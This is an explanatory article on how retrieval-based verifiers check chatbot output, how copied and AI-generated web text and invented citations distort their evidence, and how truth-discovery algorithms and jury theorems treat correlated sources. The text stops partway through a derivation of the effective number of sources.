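# Judging source reliability when the web contains AI-generated text

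## What retrieval-based verification does and how AI text enters its evidence

Retrieval-based verification means checking a statement against documents found by a search. The term now mostly refers to programs that check the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose fluent answers often mix true and false statements. Such a program, called a verifier, searches the web for each statement in an answer and uses a language model to judge whether the pages support it. Research on the subject is recent. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) selected 64 studies of fact-checking with language models for *Hallucination to Truth*, and the oldest dates from September 2022.

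Retrieval-based verification can be no better than the pages it finds. Truth discovery is a family of methods for estimating which pages to believe. These methods take a set of conflicting claims, usually without known answers to test against, and jointly infer which values are true and how reliable each source is. A source is anything that makes claims and receives a single reliability score, such as a web domain, a page, an author or a model. Its reliability, also called its accuracy, is the probability that a claim it makes is true. A verifier with good estimates could give more weight to a good page than to a bad one. The difficulty is that many web pages copy one another or come from similar language models, so their mistakes coincide.

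### One false statement, step by step

The education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva never wrote an article called "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding it in another author's reference list in December 2025, while working as a journal editor. The librarian Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to locate the article. ChatGPT answered that it existed and gave as its source a page from another journal that had cited the nonexistent article. The paid version sometimes did better because it found a social media post exposing the reference, but its conclusion changed with the wording of the question.

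ChatGPT was informally verifying its own claim here. A purpose-built verifier would be more methodical. *VeriFastScore* (2025) divides the work into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification. Suppose a chatbot's answer mentions "Williamson and Piattoeva's 2021 article 'Education governance and datafication'". Claim extraction splits this into statements that can be checked separately: an article with this title exists, Williamson is an author, Piattoeva is an author, and it appeared in 2021. For each claim, the verifier writes a search query, such as the title and a surname, and collects the results, often only the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. A language model then reads the claim with the snippets and labels it "supported" or "unsupported". In this case, the search would probably return the reference lists of papers that cite the article, and all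 four claims would match them almost word for word. Finally, the verifier combines the labels. The simplest design takes the share of supported claims, which would give this invented article a score of four out of four.

### From FActScore to the verifiers of 2026

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for these programs. They had chatbots write biographies of 183 people and took Wikipedia as the ground truth. For an answer y and a knowledge source C, the score is

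f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) / (number of claims in y),

averaged over all the questions that the chatbot does not decline to answer. ChatGPT scored 58% by human judgment. The definition rests on stated assumptions: nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, every claim weighs the same, and the pieces of information in C "do not conflict or overlap with each other". Wikipedia biographies come reasonably close to this, though even there Min and colleagues found an article that credited a film with bringing its director several awards, on the strength of a news story that did not support the statement. The search chatbot PerplexityAI had repeated the error. On the open web, pages conflict and overlap all the time.

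FActScore also has an automated version, with a published error rate below 2%. This rate is the gap between the automated and human scores for a chatbot as a whole, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. When ChatGPT served as the judge, most of its wrong verdicts marked unsupported facts as supported.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues used Google Search instead of Wikipedia as the source of evidence for SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into self-contained facts, drops those irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest through several rounds of search, in which a language model writes each query and reasons about the results. SAFE therefore uses whatever Google returns at the time as its ground truth.

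Most later systems made this process more efficient or more selective. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. VeriFastScore is a single model, trained on VeriScore's output, that extracts and judges claims in one call. FIRE (2025) keeps searching until it can decide a claim. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences and breaks up only the complicated ones. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to group related claims and to search only when it is unsure. *EAVer* also tests most of the older systems on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human-labelled claims, and counts how many of the unsupported claims each system let through.

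| Verifier | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, no search | 0 | 61% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 36% |

GPT-4.1 was also the model inside the older pipelines, so SAFE's hundred searches did not improve its score on this measure. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the systems split answers into claims differently and Zheng and colleagues could score only claims that matched a human-labelled one. But even the best verifiers in the comparison accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

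VeriScore did far better in an audit by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while they matched each other on only 78%. Where they agreed, their labels confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances and 65% of its rejections. Because the sample held equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, these rates imply that VeriScore accepted only about 4% of the unsupported claims, compared with the 50% that Zheng and colleagues measured.

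Part of this gap may arise because people judged different things in the two tests. Amatya and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence did not settle it, so their audit seems to test whether a verdict follows from the retrieved pages. The labels in FaStFact-Bench do not depend on which pages a particular verifier finds. If this explains the gap, verifiers read their evidence fairly well, and the weakness is in the evidence. But the two tests used different answers, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

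Amatya and colleagues also measured how much the choice of evidence affects the results. When they checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, and the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The other three fifths may be true details that Wikipedia leaves out or errors that web pages support, and a score cannot distinguish the two.

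Judging models also disagree with each other. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two of them checked the same 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit comments. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. Verdicts that a claim is false seem especially unreliable. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts agreed with the judging model least often on refuted claims. They tend to differ over whether a page contradicts the claim or just doesn't mention it.

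### What the verifier makes of agreement

As described by their makers, these pipelines have no stage that establishes where a page got its information. The judging model receives a claim and the retrieved text. If five snippets repeat the claim and none contradicts it, the model returns "supported". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE sends five queries for each fact and often gets duplicate results. In one example, the snippets were repetitive and misleading, and SAFE accepted that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations.

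Some verifiers account for conflicting evidence. ElementCheck labels a claim "not enough information" when the retrieved pages contradict each other and nothing resolves the contradiction. But this safeguard works only if the search returns at least one page that disputes the claim. Such pages are rare for a nonexistent article, because hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a paper does not exist.

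Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied how many of the passages given to a model were false, using models that are now old. GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly from memory. Yigit-Sert then gave it three passages per question and told it to choose the most reliable information if they conflicted. When all three passages came from Wikipedia, it abandoned 38% of its correct answers, apparently because automatic retrieval had brought in noise. It abandoned 42% when one of the three passages was false, 46% when two were, and 57% when all three were. This trend fits the idea that the model is swayed by how many passages support a claim, but the first two increases are only three questions each, out of 74.

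Counting pages works when the pages are conditionally independent, which means that if you already know the truth, knowing one page's claim doesn't help you predict another's. Two pages that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong one time in a hundred if they err independently, so their agreement is good evidence. If the second page copied its text from the first, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second page adds no evidence.

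### Copying and common causes

People produced false agreement between sources long before chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", which Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. Neither the article nor the journal it was attributed to existed, yet the citation index Web of Science showed almost 400 citations to the article, according to Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017). Anyone who doubted the article could have looked it up, found hundreds of scholars citing it, and cited it too. This is circular sourcing, in which a claim spreads by repetition and the repetitions are then treated as proof. The webcomic *xkcd* popularised the name "citogenesis" for the version in which an error in Wikipedia passes into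 published work, which Wikipedia then cites. Careless citation habits help this continue. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it.

The phantom reference spread by copying, in which one source takes a value from another, directly or through intermediaries. Language models can also lead sources to agree without any contact. If two students in different countries ask the same model for literature on data in school governance, it may give both of them the same invented article. Their reference lists would then contain the same error, even though neither student had seen the other's essay. This is a common-cause error, a mistake shared by sources that did not copy each other but have a common origin, such as a model or its training data. Such errors need not be rare. According to the editors' summary in Digital Humanities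 Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a study of the Williamson and Piattoeva reference found that such inventions recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways.

A copied error has a first appearance, and the copyist sometimes reproduces its wording or misprints, whereas a common-cause error can turn up on unconnected pages in any order and in different words. Both mechanisms can contribute to the same error. Tay suspects that the 43 citations came partly from people copying reference lists, partly from chatbots that found the reference online, and partly from chatbots that made up variants of it. The reference's origin is also uncertain, since some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although their outlets are so poor that the dates may be wrong.

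### Three ways in

Evidence is contaminated when it contains copied or model-generated text that can repeat errors, whether or not anyone intended this. AI-generated text reaches a verifier by three main routes, whatever share of web pages it now makes up.

The most ordinary way for AI text to enter the evidence is through rewrites of existing pages. The Slop News' *researchers invented fake disease ai believed every word* retells a *Nature* news story on a site that calls itself an AI newsroom. A rewrite like this may be entirely accurate, but a verifier that retrieves both pages counts one source as two. If the original had contained a mistake, the rewrite would very likely have repeated it.

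Model errors also enter the record as fact when people publish what a model gave them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Half of them were from EMNLP 2025. Specialists in language models had reviewed and accepted these papers. A single score for each source hides this kind of problem, because a conference's papers can be highly reliable in their findings and much less so in their bibliographies.

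People can also plant false evidence deliberately. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts how, in 2024, scientists posted papers online about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. They also invented the authors' names and a funder called the University of Fellowship of the Ring. Several chatbots then presented the disease as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, so did three researchers in India, who cited the planted papers as legitimate in an article in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*. The journal later retracted the article, but until then a search could have returned the planted papers together with an apparently separate confirmation from a medical journal.

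In all these cases, the verifier lacks provenance, a record of where a text or claim came from, who made it and when. The Slop News names its sources at the foot of the page, but most copies do not. Google Scholar can make matters worse. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create an entry for the missing work, with a citation count, which then looks like evidence that the work exists. Tay recommends research tools that search curated databases of scholarly works, such as OpenAlex. These tools appear to show only references that they can match to an indexed work. This is a good remedy for academic papers, but no such database exists for most other claims. Wikipedia is the nearest substitute, and in the test by Amatya and colleagues it supported only two fifths as many claims as the web did.

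Verifiers will therefore keep relying on open web pages whose history they mostly cannot see. How strongly does agreement among these pages support a claim when their errors are not independent, and can verifiers use truth discovery to estimate this from the claims themselves?

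## How truth-discovery algorithms estimate reliability from conflicting claims

Truth-discovery algorithms start without knowing which sources are reliable or which claims are true. They estimate the two together, because each estimate depends on the other. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the rule these methods share, which is that a source that often gives true values gets a high reliability score, and a value that reliable sources support counts as true. The algorithm starts with a guess, often that all sources are equally reliable. It then works out which values have the best support, rescores every source against those values, and repeats the two steps until the scores settle.

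### From accuracy to votes

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give a Bayesian version of this procedure and illustrate it with an example about where five database researchers work. Three sources make the following claims, and Source 1 is right about all five researchers.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
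| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

A majority vote gets every row right except Carey's, where it ends in a three-way tie. On the other four researchers, Source 1 matches the majority every time, Source 2 three times and Source 3 only twice. A sensible reader would therefore lean towards Source 1's answer for Carey, UC Irvine, and the Bayesian model calculates how confident to be in it.

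Suppose that each question has one true value and n false ones. A source with accuracy A names the true value with probability A. When it errs, the model assumes that it is equally likely to name any of the false values, so it names a particular one with probability (1 − A)/n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

nA / (1 − A),

which is how many times likelier the source is to name a value if that value is true than if another one is. When sources err independently, these ratios multiply. It is easier to add their logarithms, so each source gets a vote of weight

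w = log₂( nA / (1 − A) ).

The score C(v) of a value v is the sum of the weights of the sources that claim it. If all the values were equally likely beforehand, the probability that v is true is

P(v) = 2^C(v) / (sum of 2^C(u) over all n + 1 possible values u),

where a value that nobody claims has a score of 0.

For Carey, Dong and colleagues take accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and assume five false values. The weights are then about 7.3, 2.9 and 1.7. Raising 2 to these powers gives 161.7 for UC Irvine, 7.5 for AT&T and 3.3 for BEA, and the three unclaimed values add 1 each. UC Irvine's probability is 161.7/175.5, or about 0.92, against 0.04 for AT&T and 0.02 for BEA. (The weights printed in *Data Fusion* are 4.7, 2 and 1.5, which do not follow from its formula, although the final probability there is almost the same.)

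Source 3 has a positive vote even though it is wrong more often than it is right. A vote drops to zero only when A = 1/(n + 1), the accuracy of a random guess, which is one in six here. On a yes/no question n is 1, so a source must be right more than half the time to count in favour of its own answer. The model also treats agreement as stronger evidence when n is larger, because two careless sources with a hundred possible false values would rarely give the same one by chance. This is reasonable for random typing errors in a phone number, but much less so for a popular misconception.

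### Running the iteration

In the Carey calculation, the accuracies were given. In practice the program has to estimate them, which it does by setting each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that source claims. The table below shows what happens when all three sources start at an accuracy of 0.8. The last column gives the probability that UC Irvine is correct, calculated from the accuracies in the same row.

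| Round | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Carey at UC Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

So the program breaks the tie correctly without being given any correct answers, but its estimates become overconfident. If the iteration continues, Source 1's estimated accuracy approaches 1, where its vote would have infinite weight, even though the estimate is based on only five answers. Dong and colleagues warn against assigning very high or very low accuracies for this reason. They expect the averaging to prevent such extremes, but it does not in an example this small.

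The full example has two more sources that copied their lists from Source 3, one of them adding a mistake. If all five sources start with a score of 0.8 and the program treats them as independent, a single round raises Source 3 to 0.98 and lowers Source 1, the only perfect source, to 0.42. This happens because the copies give Source 3's wrong answers about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy the most votes, and the program then lowers Source 1's score for disagreeing with them. Later rounds do not correct this, because they start from these scores.

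The method therefore needs sources that do better than guessing, enough questions answered by several sources, and errors that are independent given the true answer. The basic model assumes this independence, but Dong and colleagues add a step that checks for copying.

### What other methods change

TruthFinder (Yin et al., 2008) is an older method that measures support more simply. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) explains that it multiplies together the probabilities that each source behind a value is wrong. Two sources with an accuracy of 0.8 leave a 4% chance that both are wrong, and a third reduces it to 0.8%. Sources that claim something else do not count against the value, so two contradictory values can both receive high scores. TruthFinder also lets similar values support each other. For example, a bookseller who lists two of a book's three authors lends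 some support to the full list. A damping factor lowers all the scores to allow for sources that are not independent, but it is the same for the whole data set, so it cannot identify which claims were copied.

The Dawid-Skene model was developed in 1979 to estimate the error rates of doctors who had recorded facts about the same patients. It replaces each source's single accuracy with a table showing how often the source gives each answer for each possible truth. If 90% of the claims in a collection are true, a website that endorses all of them is 90% accurate, and so is a careful website that misjudges one in ten of both the true and the false claims. The Dawid-Skene model can distinguish the two websites, and it gives no weight to an endorsement from the first. However, it has to estimate more numbers from the same claims. It does this by expectation-maximisation, a general procedure that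 alternates between estimating the hidden truths and the error rates, much like the iteration above.

*A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) applies a similar distinction to questions with several true answers, such as who appears in a film. Its Latent Truth Model gives each source a sensitivity, the share of true facts that it lists, and a specificity, the share of false ones that it leaves out. In the paper's example, Netflix names only one of three *Harry Potter* actors, while an invented site, BadSource.com, names two of them and adds Johnny Depp. Both have an accuracy of one half, but an actor listed by Netflix is much more likely to be correct. The model also treats a site that lists part of a cast as denying the actors it leaves out, and it gives that denial more weight if the site's lists are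 usually complete.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on claims from 12 sources about the directors of about 15,000 films, after removing films with no conflicting claims. On 100 films that they labelled by hand, the model classified 89% of the claimed directors correctly, compared with 82% for majority voting. TruthFinder accepted every claim, so its accuracy was 73%, the share of claims that were true.

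All these models treat a near miss as simply wrong unless someone adds a correction. CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous data), published in 2014, starts instead from the distance between a source's value and the estimated truth. It belongs to a family of methods that the survey by Li and colleagues expresses as an optimisation problem: choose the truths and the source weights that minimise

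the sum, over all sources and questions, of w(S) × d(value claimed by S, estimated truth).

The distance d can be 0 for matching names and 1 for different ones, and the squared difference for numbers. CRH requires the sum of e^(−w) over the sources to equal 1, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would make the weighted error zero. Each source's weight is then minus the logarithm of its share of the total error. For the height of Mount Everest, where the survey found search results of 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet, the estimate is a weighted average that lies closest to the sources with the best record on other claims. This suits measurements with random errors but does not help if most of the sources have copied the same outdated figure.

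### Scoring the web by its facts

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to the open web came from Google. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, estimated the accuracy of web pages from 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from them, each in a form such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In a small example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the pages and between them report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. An ordinary truth-discovery method would treat the two answers as tied and might attribute the programs' errors to the pages. *Knowledge-Based Trust* therefore estimates whether the page really states each reported fact and whether the fact is true, along with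 the quality of each page and each extraction program.

About three quarters of the web addresses yielded fewer than five facts each, often too few to compare, so one version of the method pooled small pages from the same site to get a usable estimate. Dong, Gabrilovich and their colleagues could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They inspected 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off the site's topic or badly extracted, none for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale of PageRank, Google's older measure of a page's standing, which depends on the links pointing to it. Conversely, 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

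This is good evidence that the scores measure something other than popularity. But the inspection covered only high-scoring sites, so it cannot show how many good sites the method gave low scores.

Adding outside information improved the results more than refining the model did. Separating extraction errors from page errors reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Using Freebase, a curated database of facts, to estimate each source's starting accuracy, instead of setting it at 0.8, reduced the error further, to 0.054. The true gain from this second change may be smaller because the grading also relied on Freebase. The method did not correct for sites that copied from each other, because copy detection could not yet handle billions of pages.

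### What the claims cannot settle

Labelled answers help because they show whether sources are usually right or usually wrong, which may be impossible to tell from the claims alone. If two sources answer yes/no questions independently and each is right 90% of the time, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions. Two sources that are each right only 10% of the time also agree on 82%. In general, if you reverse every true answer and replace every accuracy A with 1 − A, the probability of the observed claims stays the same. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and collecting more claims of the same kind can't resolve it.

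Programs avoid this problem by assuming that most sources are fairly reliable. Zhao and colleagues build this assumption into the Latent Truth Model as a prior, an initial belief that sources seldom list false facts. For the film data, they give the prior the weight of about 10,000 imaginary observations per source. They explain that without it, the model could swap the true and false labels on every claim and still fit the data well.

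Questions with many possible answers avoid the problem only if sources err independently, so that their errors scatter over different false values while accurate sources agree on the truth. Suppose that on each of a hundred questions the same seven pages give one answer and the same three give another. The seven may be right and the three share a source of error, or the reverse, and the claims would be identical in both cases. The Bayesian model, starting with accuracies of 0.8 and five false values, gives odds of 160,000 to 1 in favour of the seven on the first question, but nearly all this confidence comes from assuming that the pages err independently.

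A table that Li and colleagues use in their survey to explain truth discovery has a smaller version of the same difficulty. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
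| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

According to the survey, truth discovery identifies Source 2 as the most reliable and so finds all six correct birthplaces, including Hawaii for Obama, which a majority vote would miss. But the pattern of agreement is the same for Sources 2 and 3. They agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, while Source 1 agrees with Source 3 on Obama and with Source 2 on Washington. A method that uses only agreement between sources must therefore give Sources 2 and 3 the same score. If it accepts Hawaii for Obama over the majority answer, it must also accept Maryland for Washington, and it cannot choose between Porbandar and Mumbai for Gandhi. Readers can see that Source 2 is better because they already know where Obama was born.

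A few labelled questions can be enough to break such a tie. If a source is right either 90% or 10% of the time, one correct answer to a labelled question multiplies the odds that its rate is 90% by nine, and three correct answers multiply them by 729. But the rival groups must disagree on the labelled questions, so checking Lincoln's birthplace would not help choose between Sources 2 and 3.

### Stock prices and flight times

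Researchers have mostly judged truth-discovery algorithms by experiment, as Singleton and Booth (2022) point out in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) reported the most informative early test on web data in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*. Every weekday in July 2011, they collected 16 kinds of figures, such as closing price and trading volume, for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites. In December they collected the times and gates of 1,200 flights a day from 38 websites. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be clean, since errors could lose people money or make them miss a flight.

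On a typical day, the stock sites averaged 86% accuracy and the flight sites 80%. One stock site had stopped updating in June and was right 6% of the time. About half of the stock conflicts that Li and colleagues examined came from ambiguity, such as whether a dividend was quarterly or annual. More than half of the flight conflicts were plain errors.

They then compared majority voting with 15 methods that weight sources. The table gives the share of correct answers on one day for voting and five of those methods. In the "known" columns, the program received each source's measured accuracy instead of estimating it.

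| Method | Stocks | Stocks, accuracy known | Flights | Flights, accuracy known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | – | 86.4% | – |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 92.3% | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| Basic Bayesian model | 89.9% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 91.0% |
| Bayesian, allowing for popular errors | 89.2% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Bayesian, separate accuracy for each kind of figure | 93.0% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
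| Bayesian, with copy detection | 89.2% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

On the flight data, 11 of the 15 weighted methods did worse than counting votes. When given the sources' measured accuracies, all 15 did better than voting on both subjects. The formulas for combining votes were therefore sound, and the methods failed at estimating the accuracies. The results with measured accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the same answers were used to measure the accuracies and to grade the methods, but this can hardly account for a rise from 79% to 96%.

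Li and colleagues trace the failure on the flight data to groups of sites that shared poor data. One group of five sites was 71% accurate, and another group of four was 53% accurate. Their shared errors often got the most votes, so the methods scored these sites as accurate and gave lower scores to sites that disagreed, as in the example with the two copies of Source 3. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group, the accuracy of plain voting rose from 86.4% to 92.7%. Copying was also common among the stock sites, but the largest group there was 92% accurate and did little harm.

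In the flight data, when 50% to 60% of the sites gave the most common value, that value was right only half the time. Li and colleagues also added sites in order of quality and coverage, and most methods did best with five sites on the stock data and nine on the flight data. Adding more sites after that mostly lowered the score.

The table's single-day results can mislead. The version with a separate accuracy for each kind of figure lost to voting on flights that day, but over the whole month it averaged 95.6%, well above voting at 88.7%. TruthFinder averaged 81.8%, still below voting. The stock results have another weakness, because the "correct" figures came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, all of which were also among the sources. If those five shared an error, methods that repeated it would have been scored as correct. The flight answers came from the airlines' own websites,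 which makes them the better test.

Even the best method on the flight data, which used copy detection, made mistakes that no reweighting of sources seems likely to fix. Li and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes. Knowing the sources' exact accuracies would have corrected ten, and knowing which sources copied from others would have corrected another two. In seven of the remaining eight, more than half of the sites gave the wrong value, and at most three other sites agreed with the airline.

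### Is the weighting worth it?

Waguih and Berti-Équille reimplemented 12 methods and ran them on five real datasets to find which was best: book authors, flights, weather, city populations and biographies. A different method won on each dataset. The winner beat majority voting by 3.2 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.2 points on biographies to 9.1 on flights, where the winning method accounted for copying. Someone who had to choose a method without knowing the correct answers would probably gain less. On flights, TruthFinder again did worse than majority voting.

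Some of the scores also need careful reading. On book authors, a method related to Dawid-Skene scored 100% for precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, and 0% for specificity. This is possible only if the claims used to grade it included no false ones, in which case accepting every claim would give 100% precision. The Latent Truth Model came last on the same collection, with a precision of 86%, although Zhao and colleagues had reported 100% on a version of that collection. Different priors may explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues insisted on a strong prior that sources seldom list false facts. The settings that Waguih and Berti-Équille chose appear to reflect the opposite assumption, but so weakly that the data can easily override it.

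Real collections rarely come with a complete set of correct answers, so Waguih and Berti-Équille also generated artificial ones, each with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. When most sources were usually right, nearly every method scored close to 100%, and so did voting. In the harshest setting, 80% of the sources were always wrong and 20% always right. Most methods then found the truth only 10% to 40% of the time when each question had just a few different answers, which was worse than guessing. They improved as the number of different answers grew, presumably because the wrong sources then disagreed with one another.

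## Why agreement among correlated sources is weaker evidence

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting agreement goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who studied majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every juror has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that whether one juror is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

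Suppose the jurors are web pages, each right about a yes/no question 60% of the time. The majority of three pages is right if all three are right (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of about 65%. The figure rises to 75% with 11 pages and 98% with 101. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that even if 100,000 voters were each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, because real electorates are not infallible.

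The calculation multiplies 0.6 by 0.6, which is valid only if the pages are independent. If two of the three pages copied the third, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single page. Other patterns of dependence can make the majority less reliable than a single page. *Bounds on the competence of a homogeneous jury* (2012) derives the best and worst results for a jury whose correlations are unknown, and finds that the worst can fall below 50%. For example, suppose all three pages are right 40% of the time, and exactly one is right the other 60% of the time, with each page equally likely to be that one. Each page is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time. If instead exactly two pages were right 90% of the time, with each pair equally likely, and none were right otherwise, the majority would be right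 90% of the time. These patterns are contrived, but they show that knowing each source's exact reliability still leaves a wide range of possible reliabilities for the majority.

### What common causes do to a majority

Errors with a common cause violate the independence assumption even if no juror copies another. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from communicating so they can't influence each other. But the advisers all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one adviser is wrong, the shared figures are probably misleading, so the others are probably wrong too. This is true even given the correct answer, so the advisers' judgments are not conditionally independent.

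Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by holding fixed both the truth and everything that influences several advisers at once, which together they call the problem. Given the problem, only private differences between advisers remain, so it is reasonable to treat their votes as independent. But an adviser's accuracy now varies from problem to problem. In their illustration, half of all problems are easy, and each adviser gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each adviser gets them right 49% of the time. A single adviser is therefore right 74% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 advisers is right only about 63% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%. On difficult problems each adviser is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

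This example has an unusual mix of problems. For a more typical mix, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that accuracy is more often high than low, meaning that an accuracy of 60% is at least as common as one of 40%, 70% at least as common as 30%, and so on. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones, as Condorcet concluded, but their reliability levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of problems on which individuals are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the majority will be right no more than 80% of the time, however many advisers there are. Similarly, if a shared origin misleads most web pages on one question in five, a verifier that counts pages will get about one question in five wrong, whether it reads a hundred pages or a million.

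Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reviews how much correlation a crowd can tolerate. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority vote of a growing crowd still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their errors move together, is small enough. Pivato extends this result to questions with many answers and to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance shrinks as the crowd grows. On the web, it would shrink if pages formed many small copying groups, because two pages picked at random would then rarely belong to the same group. But it would not if a single encyclopedia article or language model supplied a fixed share of the pages however many there were. In 1995 Ladha also studied a model of contagion, in which each vote makes further votes of the same kind more likely, and found that the group is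 more reliable than an individual but does not become infallible.

A simpler model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as classical, has one opinion leader whom everyone else copies with probability c. Suppose that the leading page is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and so is every other page when it works alone. When the leader is wrong, another page is right only if it works alone and gets the answer right, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − c). This is above one half when c is below 0.375, so the majority of a very large crowd is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. When c is above 0.375, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes and is right only 80% of the time, even with thousands of pages. The correlation between two followers in this model is c², which is only 0.14 at the threshold. Even a weak correlation can therefore remove the whole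 benefit of consulting many pages if it comes from one origin that reaches all of them.

### The effective number of sources

When correlated sources estimate a number, such as a city's population, a simple formula gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of independent sources that would carry as much information. Suppose that n pages each give an estimate whose error averages zero and has variance σ², the usual measure of scatter, and that the errors of any two pages have correlation r. The errors are unrelated if r is 0 and identical if r is 1.

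The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is rσ² here. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

Var(average) = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

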